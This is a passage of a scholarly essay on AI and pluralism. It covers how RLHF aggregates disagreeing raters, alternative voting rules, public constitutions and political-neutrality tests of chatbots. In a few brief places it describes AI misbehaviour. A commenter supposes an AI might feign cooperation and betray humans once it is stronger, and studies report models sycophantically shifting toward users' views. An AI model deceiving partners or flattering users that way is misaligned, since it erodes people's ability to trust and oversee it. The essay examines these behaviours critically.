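Some writers on artificial intelligence worry that most people could end up in that position. The blog No Set Gauge traces much of modern freedom to rulers' need for their subjects. Bronze weapons were scarce enough for a small elite to monopolise, but cheap iron weapons made large armies important. Armoured knights later concentrated power again, until mass-produced firearms spread it out. Modern democracies developed when states depended on large armies and skilled workers. Trade had a similar effect between countries, because people who depend on one another have good reason not to use force.

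In a LessWrong discussion of that essay, one commenter argues that advanced AI could end this dependence. Most technology of the last two centuries increased the power of societies whose members traded and worked together. If AI and robots could do nearly all human work, a government or company could manage without most of the population, and liberal institutions would lose the practical advantage that helped them spread.

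Przeworski's calculation can also be applied to the winners. Suppose that keeping the rules is worth 5.2 to a ruling party. Abolishing elections would bring it 8, but strikes, mutinies and lost taxes would take away 4, leaving 4, so the party keeps the rules. If machines did most of the work and the policing, those losses might fall to 1, leaving 7, and the party would do better by abolishing elections. The losers would also have less to fight with. If fighting was now worth only 1 to them, even a permanent minority, for whom staying is worth 2.8, would stay, and the country would be at peace only because the losers could no longer resist.

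Oil provides a partial precedent, since a government funded by oil needs fewer taxpayers. Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries exporting a lot of oil tended to be less democratic. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and reported in 2011 that growing dependence on oil did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. So rulers who don't need their citizens' money don't always take away their rights, though Norway's government still needed its people to work, serve in the army and vote.

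No Set Gauge calls on engineers to develop technologies that protect people from coercion, such as encryption, better defences against epidemics, home energy and AI models that individuals control. It admits that self-sufficiency can conflict with the mutual dependence that makes people treat each other well. Another commenter doubts that defensive technology is enough, because someone strong can beat a password out of its owner. He thinks freedom depended on weak people being able to hurt strong ones, as a peasant with a gun could kill a knight. He also thinks AI weapons would mostly help the strong.

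Nobody has built machines that could replace most of a country's workers and soldiers, and the companies developing AI still need chip factories, power stations and staff. But the argument makes it important to know whether people respect one another's rights only because it benefits them. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says that a boundary between people can hold for two reasons, hard power and ethics. He believes that many people hold the ethical view that it is wrong to take over a weaker neighbour's land, even if they would get away with it and use the land better.

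Carlsmith's example is a sect of kind, law-abiding people whose one peculiarity is spending their money on making paperclips. A liberal society would leave them alone, as it does stamp collectors and Mormons. Carlsmith imagines that they become the most powerful group through honest work and legal trade, while still respecting everyone else's rights. He would still consider it a catastrophe if most of the universe's resources went into paperclips, but he thinks this differs morally from an attack and doesn't justify the same kind of violence in response. He extends the argument to AI systems with strange values, if they have interests that matter morally and are willing to cooperate. He does not claim that these liberal norms are neutral, since they forbid slavery and torture even on private property.

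Carlsmith grants that the practical benefits of such norms often depend on the parties having roughly equal power. But he expects that humans and AI systems may be close enough in power at some important stages for a fair bargain to be useful to both. One commenter replies that this balance could be temporary. A person who wants allies has to be charming, useful or generous, whereas an AI system might run more copies of itself. Few people can pretend to cooperate for years and then betray their partners when the balance shifts, but an AI system might be patient enough.

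Carlsmith stipulates that the paperclip makers in his story will go on respecting other people's rights once they are dominant. Real neighbours can't know this about each other in advance. While two sides are evenly matched, both have reason to keep the rules, so their behaviour doesn't reveal whether they believe in them. A sixteenth-century Protestant minority might have asked a Catholic king for toleration in the same words whether it valued religious freedom or was asking only because it had no army.

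## Training one AI system on incompatible values

An AI system's values depend partly on how a company trains it, and training uses the judgements of people who often disagree. A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude answers Catholics, atheists and Orthodox Jews with the same underlying model. The company therefore makes a collective decision for all of them, though it usually doesn't describe it that way.

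Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his dying father wants him to promise to keep the Sabbath. He no longer believes in God and would not keep the promise. The chatbot could give three answers:

- A advises him to make the promise, because it would comfort his father.
- B sets out the case for and against, and leaves the decision to him.
- C advises him to refuse, because the promise would be a lie.

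Of 100 people who judge these answers, 55 rank them A > B > C and 45 rank them B > C > A. The 45 put B first because they think the decision is his, and C above A because they would rather the chatbot defend honesty than recommend a false promise.

### From paired answers to one score

Companies can use such judgements through preference training, whose best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It has four steps:

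1. A model writes several answers to the same question.
2. Raters each read two of the answers and choose the better one.
3. Engineers fit a "reward model", which gives each answer a score *r*, so that the scores predict the raters' choices as well as possible. In the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a rater chooses A over B is 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))).
4. They train the chatbot to write answers with higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

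The disagreement disappears in step 3. If 55 raters in 100 choose A over B, the formula gives A a lead of about 0.2. The lead is the same whether all 100 find the answers almost equally good and waver between them, or 55 are certain about A and 45 are certain about B. The reward model has no information about who made each choice, so it treats a division between two camps as noise.

Step 4 can then make the chatbot give the leading answer every time, even if its lead is narrow, because without the penalty that earns the highest score.

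### The answer that most raters put second

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved which answer wins. If raters compare all pairs equally often and there is enough data, the fitted scores rank the answers in the same order as the Borda count, here with 2 points for a first place, 1 for a second and 0 for a third:

| Answer | Points from the 55 | Points from the 45 | Total |
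|---|---|---|---|
| A | 110 | 0 | 110 |
| B | 55 | 90 | 145 |
| C | 0 | 45 | 45 |

B wins, although a majority prefers A to B. Everyone prefers B to C, which raises B's score so much that the fitted formula predicts 63 per cent of raters will choose B over A, but only 45 per cent do.

If the engineers leave out C, A wins by 55 to 45, though nobody has changed their mind about A or B. This is similar to the example in the section on voting, where whoever drafted the ballot could pick the winner. In training, a model usually writes the options, so the result may depend on which bad answers it happens to produce.

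Raters can exploit this too. If the 55 pretend to prefer C to B, A still gets 110 points, but B falls to 90 and C rises to 100, so A wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters therefore have an incentive to misreport their preferences.

B may still be the best answer for this man, since nobody ranks it last. But the Borda count can also give too little weight to people with a lot at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay. The chatbot learns to leave it out. This saves the majority a little time but may deprive poorer students of their chance to go to college.

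No method can reliably fix this from comparisons alone, because Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons sometimes contain too little information to show which answer has the higher average benefit. They suggest at least detecting the disagreement, by fitting a range of possible scores to each answer. They tested this on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher for 25 per cent of "jailbreak" prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. The figure fell to 13 per cent for the best version of their method when they judged each answer by the bottom of its range. Judging answers this way gives something like a veto to whoever dislikes an answer most, which is sensible for bomb recipes but would also suppress any religious advice that one group strongly dislikes.

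### Lotteries instead of scores

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing RLHF's implicit Borda count with a maximal lottery, a voting rule that gives each answer a probability, chosen so that no other lottery would beat it on average in majority comparisons. If one answer beats every other by a majority, the chatbot always gives that answer. If the majorities form a cycle, as they did over the three school policies, the chatbot varies its answer, and with three equal groups it would give each policy a third of the time.

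They prove that an existing training method, Nash learning from human feedback, approximates this rule. In Nash learning, engineers train a model to write answers that people would prefer to those of any rival model, so no answer needs a fixed score.

On the Sabbath question, the maximal lottery always gives A, whether or not C is an option, so it avoids one oddity of the Borda count. But the 45 get the answer they like least, and they become a permanent minority if the raters divide into the same camps on other questions.

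Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, compare training methods by how much average benefit users lose in the worst case. They define a method's distortion as the highest average benefit that any model could provide, divided by what the trained model provides. A distortion of 2 means that users get half of what was possible. If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

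(β / 2) × (1 + *e*^−β) / (1 − *e*^−β)

where benefits run from 0 to 1 and β measures how reliably people choose the answer that is better for them. At β = 5, someone who gains 0.2 more from one answer than from another picks it 73 per cent of the time. The formula then gives about 2.5, so even the best method can only guarantee about two fifths of the possible benefit.

Nash learning reaches this limit. When β is large, RLHF's worst case is at least about twice as bad, and it can be far worse once engineers add the penalty for departing from the original model. Ordinary losses may be much smaller than these worst cases. Calling the average the right goal is also a value judgement, which Arrow would have rejected.

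A chatbot doesn't have to give everybody the same answer. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) uses this to extend the guarantee of Gölz and colleagues to several groups at once, even overlapping ones. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer, and the training limits allow the model to give it, the model can serve that group almost as well as possible. In a test with simulated comparisons based on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning.

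Coffee is an easy case, because people rarely mind what their neighbours drink. The designer also has to name the groups before training starts. The man with the dying father was raised Orthodox and no longer believes, so the answer he gets may depend on whether the designer included a group for people like him.

### Showing the range, adapting to the user or matching the population

Pluralistic alignment means designing AI systems to serve people with different values without imposing one set. In 2024 Taylor Sorensen and colleagues divided it into three forms (summarised in Kazeev and Phan, *Position*, 2026). An "Overton" model presents the range of reasonable answers, a "steerable" model adopts a particular perspective when asked, and a "distributional" model gives each answer as often as the population would.

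The table applies these designs to the Sabbath question, assuming that users divide in the same way as the raters and that the distributional model matches people's first choices.

| Design | Answer given | Users who get their first choice (%) | Users who get their last choice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF (Borda count) | B | 45 | 0 |
| Maximal lottery | A | 55 | 45 |
| Overton | B | 45 | 0 |
| Steerable | A or B, to suit the user | 100 | 0 |
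| Distributional | A 55% of the time, B 45% | about 51 | about 25 |

The Overton model gives B because its designer decided in advance to show the range of answers, whatever the raters preferred. But somebody must still decide which answers are reasonable enough to include. The model is named after the "Overton window", the range of opinions the public finds acceptable. Among white voters in South Carolina in 1830, that range included defences of slavery and excluded calls to abolish it.

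The distributional model does poorly here because a user gets only one answer from the distribution. It would be more useful for predicting survey results or for advising a committee that consults it many times. Its designer must also choose which population to match, which might be the man's congregation, his country or everyone with an internet connection. Sorensen and colleagues also reported evidence that preference training can move a model's answers further from those of real populations.

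The steerable model seems to satisfy everyone for the same reason that private rights do, and it works best when an answer affects only the person who asked for it. When a son consults the model before making his father a promise he won't keep, the father has no say in which perspective it adopts. The designer decides whether the father's interests count and which perspectives are off limits.

### Principles from a public panel

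Another approach is to let members of the public write the principles a model is trained on. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles. It then uses the principles to choose between pairs of answers, and these choices replace many of those made by human raters. Anthropic originally chose the principles itself.

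In 2023 Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to draft an alternative. The sample resembled the adult population in age, gender, income and region. Participants used Polis, an online platform, to propose 1,127 principles and cast 38,252 votes on them. The software identified two groups that voted differently but agreed about most principles. The organisers kept principles that had enough support in both groups, merged similar ones and rewrote them as instructions for a model.

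The resulting constitution shared about half its ideas with Anthropic's own and emphasized impartiality and accessibility more. Anthropic trained one model on each. The models performed about equally well in language and mathematics tests, and their answers reflected similar political views. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias in a test covering nine social categories, such as age and religion.

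The Collective Constitutional AI experiment gave ordinary people real influence over a model's rules, but its organisers chose to consult only Americans and to require support from both groups. That requirement, like the one in Community Notes, selects for agreement, so it leaves out the principles that divide the groups most.

Principles that people agree on can also conflict when a model applies them. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that telling a model to be helpful and harmless states the conflict between those aims without resolving it. Both groups of Americans might want a chatbot to value honesty and compassion, but the man's question is difficult because those values conflict in his case.

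In later projects, companies have kept the final decision. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had taken one principle, on respect for disability rights, from the public experiment. In 2025 OpenAI asked roughly 1,000 people in various countries to judge model answers, compared their views with its written rules and adopted some of the changes those views implied.

LaCroix would see this as a problem of governance. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026), he argues that we should ask for whom a system is aligned and what is lost by aligning it that way, and that the people it affects need ways to contest the decisions behind it. A panel that meets once and can only advise gives them little power to contest those decisions.

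### Terms that each party could accept

Contractualist proposals look for terms that everyone could accept, rather than those most people prefer. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argued in 2020 that AI developers should look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, and that they don't need to find the true moral theory. To find such principles, he considered looking for an overlapping consensus on human rights, having people choose without knowing their own position, and voting.

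Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues proposed in 2025 that everyone with a stake in an AI system should negotiate its standards, and that these standards should depend on the system's role. For a chatbot that gives family advice, the parties might agree that it should respect the user's convictions but not help him deceive relatives about serious matters. This rule would protect the father even though he isn't a user. The voting rules would protect him only if people like him were among the raters.

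Laura Weidinger, Gabriel and colleagues tested one part of this approach in 2023, in five experiments with about 2,500 participants. People chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help members of a group. Those who didn't know their own position in the group more often chose the principle of helping the worst-off member. But the researchers hid only who would start with an advantage. Hiding people's religions from them would be much harder, and it may also favour liberal values, as Nagel argued against Rawls's idea of choosing without knowing one's own view of a good life.

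The conclusion also depends on how the imagined parties deal with risk. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, notes that the economist John Harsanyi reached utilitarianism from a similar thought experiment. Someone who wants the best expected result, with an equal chance of being anyone, will maximise the average and may accept a terrible outcome for a few, whereas Rawls's choosers would protect the worst-off. A contractualist designer must therefore decide how cautious the parties are, as well as who they are and which of their objections count as reasonable.

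### Whose values do current models express?

*Values in the Wild* (2025), by Saffron Huang, Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic, examined how Claude behaves in practice, using about 308,000 conversations in which it had given subjective answers. Claude strongly supported the values that users expressed in 28 per cent of these conversations and strongly resisted them in 3 per cent. The values Claude expresses may therefore often be partly the user's own. Anthropic was studying its own product, and it used another copy of Claude to do the classifying.

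*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites research that compared chatbots with national populations and found that ChatGPT had a mixed cultural profile that matched no real population. We might expect this from a system trained on a blend of many people's judgements.

A more recent result casts doubt on whether models have stable values to measure. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, put nine leading models in three simulated jobs. In one, a model monitors an industrial plant where a chemical leak is getting worse. It is told to wait for legal review, but the evidence suggests it must act immediately to prevent serious harm. In another, it must decide whether to recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer. In the third, a customer of a financial company asks what data it collects, and the model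 can answer directly or just send a link to the privacy policy.

Libert and colleagues wrote five versions of each scenario that differed only in wording, varied the stakes separately, and ran 10,500 trials per model. No model behaved coherently across all three jobs. In the most extreme case, rewording alone shifted a model's rate of choosing an action by 99 percentage points.

They conclude that such systems may not yet be the kind of thing anyone can align. Their evidence is too limited to support that, because they tested only three dilemmas and designed them so that either choice was defensible. A model might waver on such dilemmas and still reliably refuse to help with a murder. But the result is a good reason to distrust any claim about a model's values that rests on one wording of a question.

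### When the system has to act

The monitoring model must either intervene in the leak or wait, and waiting also has consequences, so it can't just present both sides. Spizzirri thinks this need to act defeats attempts to preserve plural values inside a system. A designer can score options separately on safety, legality and other goals, and discard only those that score worse than another option on every goal. But several options will usually remain, and the system must then weigh the goals against each other, pick arbitrarily or ask a human. Weighing the goals assumes a common measure, which pluralists deny exists, and people can't review every decision.

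Keeping separate scores for different values only postpones the choice between them. A legislature also has to adopt one law without proving that it has weighed every value correctly, but its decision can still be legitimate if it follows a fair procedure. Designers of an AI system could likewise set rules for who decides which cases. Libert and colleagues treat consistent waiting for human approval as a coherent policy. If the system is used at a chemical plant, the people who write that policy should include some who live downstream.

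Spizzirri objects to specifications only when they are fixed, and wants AI systems whose values keep developing through interaction. That might help when circumstances change, but it doesn't settle who may influence how the values develop. People who agreed to a system's original terms could find that other users had gradually changed them.

### A fixed floor

Kazeev and Phan think it is dangerous to make pluralism the main goal, because some values that people hold lead to corruption, poverty or failed states. They want every AI system to aim at competence, within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Systems could adapt to different cultures and make different trade-offs between legitimate values, but only if they still met this standard. For example, a chatbot would not help arrange a bribe, even in a country where most people consider bribery normal.

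They raise the same concern about contractualism. If the parties to a negotiation hold values below the floor, the procedure may legitimize those values. This is a fair objection to any procedure without limits, and Rawls excluded slavery from the agenda for a similar reason.

An obvious objection is that the floor comes from a particular culture. Kazeev and Phan answer that people everywhere say they want accurate and honest AI, even if they reward flattery in practice. They add that researchers can test the floor's components against outside evidence, such as forecasting scores. This answer works well for accuracy, since a devout user and an atheist can both want the right train times, and neither benefits if a chatbot invents a quotation from scripture.

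Lawfulness is more difficult. Kazeev and Phan use the term mainly to mean that a system should not help people escape rules that apply to everyone. They accept that a law may require silence on some topics, but they say a system should not assert what it represents as false, and that a developer may have to leave a country that demands such assertions. A ban on blasphemy could apply to everyone and require only silence, so their floor might let a government use chatbots to enforce an official religion.

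Kazeev and Phan's case for the floor also assumes that a society's success can be measured by its prosperity, happiness and working institutions. Someone who thinks a nation exists to worship God may accept less of all three. The floor also can't settle the man's question, because it limits what the chatbot asserts, not what he may say to his father.

### Keeping the conflict visible

Some critics object that a single averaged answer hides from users the fact that people disagree. Bao and colleagues complain that developers often discard training examples on which raters disagree, and that evaluators may mark a model down for asking a question instead of answering confidently. They tested four models on 91 prompts designed to involve conflicting goals, disagreements between groups or missing information. The models handled the difficulty fully in only 13.7 per cent of answers, and at least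 partly in 27.2 per cent. The prompts were synthetic and few, so these figures illustrate the problem but don't show how often it occurs in ordinary use. Neuman similarly worries that one moderate answer can hide several groups with incompatible values.

Adapting to each user can also hide conflict. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that preference training rewards chatbots for agreeing with whoever they are talking to. A Catholic and an atheist may then each hear their own views repeated. The chatbot's answers are diverse across users, but neither user encounters disagreement. Vishwarupe and colleagues want chatbots to admit the limits of a view, point out when other reasonable views conflict with it, and change position only for a reason. In a small test, two older models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, tended to shift towards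 the user's view on contested questions and seldom gave a principled reason for doing so.

Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge that somebody has to judge which reasons are principled. Some users may also not want to see the disagreement. A man at his father's bedside, for example, may have thought about honesty for weeks and only want help finding the words. A chatbot could briefly mention the other view and then help him.

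A conservative argument within AI safety holds that people should work through many of their conflicts themselves. Its supporters draw on agonism, Mouffe's view that conflict is a permanent part of politics. They fear that AI systems will adapt the world so smoothly to each person that nobody has to compromise or be told no. They think limits and disappointments help hold families and communities together. A child, for example, may resent a bedtime but still benefit from having parents who enforce it. They want AI to help communities keep their norms and manage their disputes without removing the reasons for having them.

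One idea they criticize is coherent extrapolated volition, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a powerful AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer together. The conservatives suspect that this assumes people would end up agreeing. A defender of the proposal replies that the claim is only that people would agree on some questions, and that the AI would leave the rest alone. Another critic says that the conservative argument seems to count against democracy, markets and mediation too, since all three settle conflicts efficiently. Supporters of the argument answer that they object only to solutions that bypass the people involved.

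That answer makes the argument more plausible. If the chatbot wrote the man's messages and his father's chatbot wrote the replies, the two men might reach a perfect compromise but lose their last chance to understand each other. But conflict is easier to value when losing is bearable. A small church facing the closure of its schools has little reason to value the conflict, and it might welcome an AI system that found terms the majority would accept. The church's members could still decide for themselves whether to agree to those terms.

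## AI systems as neutral speakers and mediators in debate

The man with the dying father asked a chatbot about his own family, but he could also ask it, as a voter, whether his country should keep its official church. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and everyone who uses the same chatbot gets answers from much the same model.

That makes a slanted model different from a slanted columnist. Suppose 1,000 columnists with equally large audiences each move their readers' support for an official church by 2 percentage points, some up and some down at random. Most of these shifts cancel out, so national support usually changes by less than a tenth of a point. If everyone instead consults one chatbot that shifts support by 2 points in the same direction, national support changes by the full 2 points.

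A shift of that size is realistic. Jonathan Stray's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025) describes an experiment from early 2024 in which Yujin Potter and colleagues had people discuss politics with several chatbots. Nobody had told the models to persuade anyone, but people of all political leanings became up to two points more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden. Two points is more than Donald Trump's lead in that year's popular vote.

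The shift doesn't prove that the chatbots were biased, because people may have heard good arguments. Stray also says developers shouldn't train a model to leave voting intentions unchanged, because it would have to withhold good arguments, or even lie, whenever the truth might change someone's mind. Equal effects are therefore a poor standard for chatbots, as Patten found they were for states.

### Eight ways to approximate neutrality

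*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel et al., 2025) argues that no model can be completely neutral. A moderate answer is also a political position, and silence tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. Neutrality itself promotes values such as tolerance, which some people reject. Nobody can fully check whether a model is neutral, because the effects of an answer are uncertain and a developer's intentions are hidden. Models also learn from biased text and biased raters. Because their answers vary at random, a model that is neutral on average can still give one user a slanted answer.

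These arguments rule out perfect neutrality but are weaker against the modest kinds. Fisher and colleagues accept that neutrality of justification may be possible for someone who admits that it rests on values such as tolerance. This is Patten's "downstream" position. They also quote Joseph Raz as saying that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and they propose eight ways to get closer to it. The table applies each to the question of whether to keep an official church.

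| Level | Approximation | What happens | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | Refusal | The chatbot declines to discuss the question. | The user learns nothing. |
| One answer | Avoidance | It explains when the church gained its status. | The user may be confused, and a bare fact can sound like an endorsement. |
| One answer | Reasonable pluralism | It sets out all the reasonable views. | Answers get long, and somebody must decide which views are reasonable. |
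| One answer | Output transparency | It takes a side and labels the answer as one-sided. | The answer may still sway people who read the label. |
| One system | Uniform neutrality | A bishop and an atheist get the same answer. | The answer ignores users' circumstances and may itself be biased. |
| One system | Reflective neutrality | The chatbot takes each user's side. | Users hear less from their opponents. |
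| One system | System transparency | The developer publishes the model's known leanings. | Knowing about a bias doesn't stop it from influencing people. |
| All systems | Neutrality through diversity | Users choose among chatbots with different leanings. | Some groups can't afford to build one, and some chatbots may spread falsehoods. |

A developer can't adopt all eight, because a chatbot can't give everyone the same answer and also take each user's side. The right choice also depends on the question. Someone who asks where to vote, for example, needs an address rather than a survey of viewpoints.

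Fisher and colleagues tested which approach some models from 2024 and early 2025 took. GPT-4o presented several viewpoints on 99 per cent of questions about political opinions, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side without saying so on 21 per cent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints on 69 per cent of questions about universal human rights, where the researchers wanted a plain answer. They took those rights from the Universal Declaration of 1948. Saudi Arabia abstained from the vote on the Declaration, partly because it includes the freedom to change one's religion. Treating such rights as settled is defensible, but it is a value judgement that the researchers made before the test began.

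### Maximum equal approval

Stray proposes letting the people who disagree decide whether an answer is fair. Researchers show an answer to people on each side and ask whether it fairly represents their view, among others, not whether it is the answer they would have liked best. A chatbot should then give the answer with maximum equal approval, the highest level of approval that the sides can share.

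Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, turn this into a rule with two steps. First, discard any answer if another one does better with one side and no worse with the other. Then choose the remaining answer with the smallest gap |*s*₁ − *s*₂|, where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two sides' approval. Suppose a chatbot has three possible answers about the official church:

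| Answer | Supporters who approve (%) | Opponents who approve (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Y | 62 | 60 | 2 |
| Z | 30 | 30 | 0 |

Z has the smallest gap, but the first step eliminates it because both sides prefer X and Y to it. Y then beats X, whatever the size of each side. If supporters were 70 per cent of the population, X would have 68 per cent approval overall and Y only about 61 per cent, but Y would still win. Like Community Notes, the rule therefore gives a minority something close to a veto.

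Strict equality can be wasteful. If a fourth answer were approved by 61 per cent of supporters and 75 per cent of opponents, the rule would still choose Y, although the fourth answer would please many more opponents and lower approval among supporters by one point. A rule that maximised approval on the less satisfied side would choose the fourth answer. Stray and colleagues report that such alternatives gave similar results in their data, so the problem may be rare.

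Deciding which sides count is harder. Stray would include positions that many people hold or that have consequences for many people, and he thinks a survey can handle perhaps three to five groups. Somebody has to choose the groups, and an organised campaign could make a fringe view look popular. People without a voice may not be counted as a side at all. For example, a survey of Kansas settlers in 1855 would have found two sides on slavery, neither of which included enslaved people.

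The rule can also go wrong if one side is mistaken about the facts. Stray expects people who value accuracy to reject an answer that leaves out important evidence, so the winning answer should usually be accurate. But people who believe a falsehood will tend to reject an answer that corrects it. If 85 per cent of one side and 30 per cent of the other approve of a correct answer, it will lose to a vague one that 55 per cent of each side approve of. Stray would present the flat-earth case to a user who believes the earth is flat, but not to most other users. This saves time, but gives different users different answers to a factual question.

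Stray and colleagues avoid most of this difficulty by studying only disputes about values, such as whether to tax carbon, and not factual ones, such as whether the climate is changing. Real disputes often mix the two. Patrick Henry's case for an official church, for instance, depended partly on whether such churches keep the peace.

### How developers test their models

Developers mostly test for bias without asking people on either side. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test in which a model receives pairs of requests from opposing political perspectives, such as requests for essays defending Republican and Democratic health policy. Another model grades whether the two responses are equally detailed, helpful and well supported. Anthropic used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the main grader.

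Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent for even-handedness, Grok 4 scored 96, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94. GPT-5 scored 89 and Llama 4 scored 66. Anthropic considers the differences among the top four too small to matter.

This tests neutrality of treatment, since it compares what the model does for each side. A model could pass by writing equally good propaganda for every side, so Anthropic also measured how often models acknowledged opposing views. Opus 4.1 had the highest rate, at 46 per cent. In 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8 acknowledged opposing views in political discussions substantially more often than the previous version.

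OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tests models with five questions on each of about 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A grading model checks each answer for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI found little bias in answers to calmly worded questions and moderate bias in answers to emotional ones. Angry liberal questions had the largest effect. Its GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent better than their predecessors.

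OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. The figure is low partly because most people ask about recipes, homework or code, so the share of political answers that are biased would be more informative. ChatGPT was receiving about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, so 0.01 per cent would still be 250,000 responses daily.

Using models as graders makes large tests affordable, but a grader may fail to detect a bias it shares. When Anthropic tried to check for this, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed about even-handedness on 92 per cent of the pairs of responses they both graded, whereas human raters in a similar exercise agreed on 85 per cent. That is evidence of consistency, but two models with the same bias would also agree. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* adds that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair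 in which one response looked helpful but didn't do what the user had asked. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), an audit of two online encyclopedias, used graders with different political leanings because most leading models lean the same way.

Stray and colleagues ran the most thorough independent check. They took 200 questions on 20 divisive American issues from Reddit posts, generated eight answers to each, and had 7,434 Americans rate the answers without knowing which model wrote each one. The table shows average approval on each side of an issue, from 0 (strong disapproval) to 1 (strong approval).

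| Answer | More conservative side | More liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4, told to argue the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, told to argue the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, told to give a paragraph to each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |

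Liberals approved of four of the five default answers more than conservatives did. The two sides approved of Grok's about equally, but another answer almost always got more approval from one side and no less from the other. The two-paragraph answer was the best candidate for maximum equal approval on 60 per cent of the issues, and people approved of it only slightly less than of an answer that took their side. So a short instruction can remove much of the slant that people notice.

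It did less well on the most bitterly disputed issues. On abortion, conservatives' approval fell by 26 per cent when the answer also included the other side. One participant rejected a balanced answer on school vouchers because there were "not two sides of this coin". Someone who thinks abortion is killing may likewise consider it a moral failure to give each side a paragraph, however fairly the model words it.

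Stray and colleagues criticise companies' tests for using a single liberal–conservative scale and for leaving terms such as "balance" vague. Their own data support the first complaint, since views on labour unions and the death penalty fit that scale poorly. Their complaint that the tests are proprietary is less fair to Anthropic, which published its questions and grader instructions.

### Neutrality as a condition of government contracts

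In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to give accurate answers and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires them to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and forbids developers from deliberately building in partisan judgements, unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. The order doesn't cover models that companies sell to the public.

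The White House budget office issued instructions in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. Contracts must make compliance a condition of payment. Suppliers show compliance mostly through documents, such as a description of the model and its acceptable uses, and must give government users a way to report biased answers. The budget office did not set a minimum test score for models.

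The order may affect models sold to everyone more than its scope suggests, because companies usually build one model for all their customers. Stray and colleagues say companies responded by tuning their models using neutrality tests. Fortune (2025) also presented Anthropic's test in the context of the administration's campaign, though Anthropic had been publishing bias assessments since February 2025, before the order.

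Critics object that the order's definition of neutrality is partisan. It names only one ideology, diversity, equity and inclusion, and counts "systemic racism" and "unconscious bias" among that ideology's concepts. Many social scientists consider systemic racism a fact that research can measure, while many conservatives consider it a political doctrine. The order adopts the conservative view, so a supplier can't be sure whether a model that explains the research would be judged truthful or in violation of the order.

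Supporters can reply that a government may specify the tools its staff use, just as it specifies their cars. They can also point to failures such as Google's Gemini producing pictures of racially diverse Nazi soldiers in 2024. These are good reasons to want accurate models, but they don't justify singling out one side's ideology. A neutral order would have banned deliberate slant in any direction and given examples from both parties. Compliance with the order also depends on developers' intentions, so a model that leans to one side because of its training data could comply, while one that its developers deliberately adjusted might not.

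If the government extended such rules to models for the public, it would face a stronger legal obstacle. Fisher and colleagues point out that the First Amendment protects companies' speech as well as individuals', and that the Supreme Court has treated platforms' decisions about content as protected speech.

Some researchers reject the goal of political balance. Briefly's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 has 30% less political bias* quotes the AI ethicist Thilo Hagendorff, who complains that studies treat left-leaning answers as a fault. He thinks training a model to be helpful, honest and harmless naturally produces such answers. But conservatives and liberals disagree about what is harmful, so his argument assumes an answer to part of the dispute.

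### The Habermas Machine

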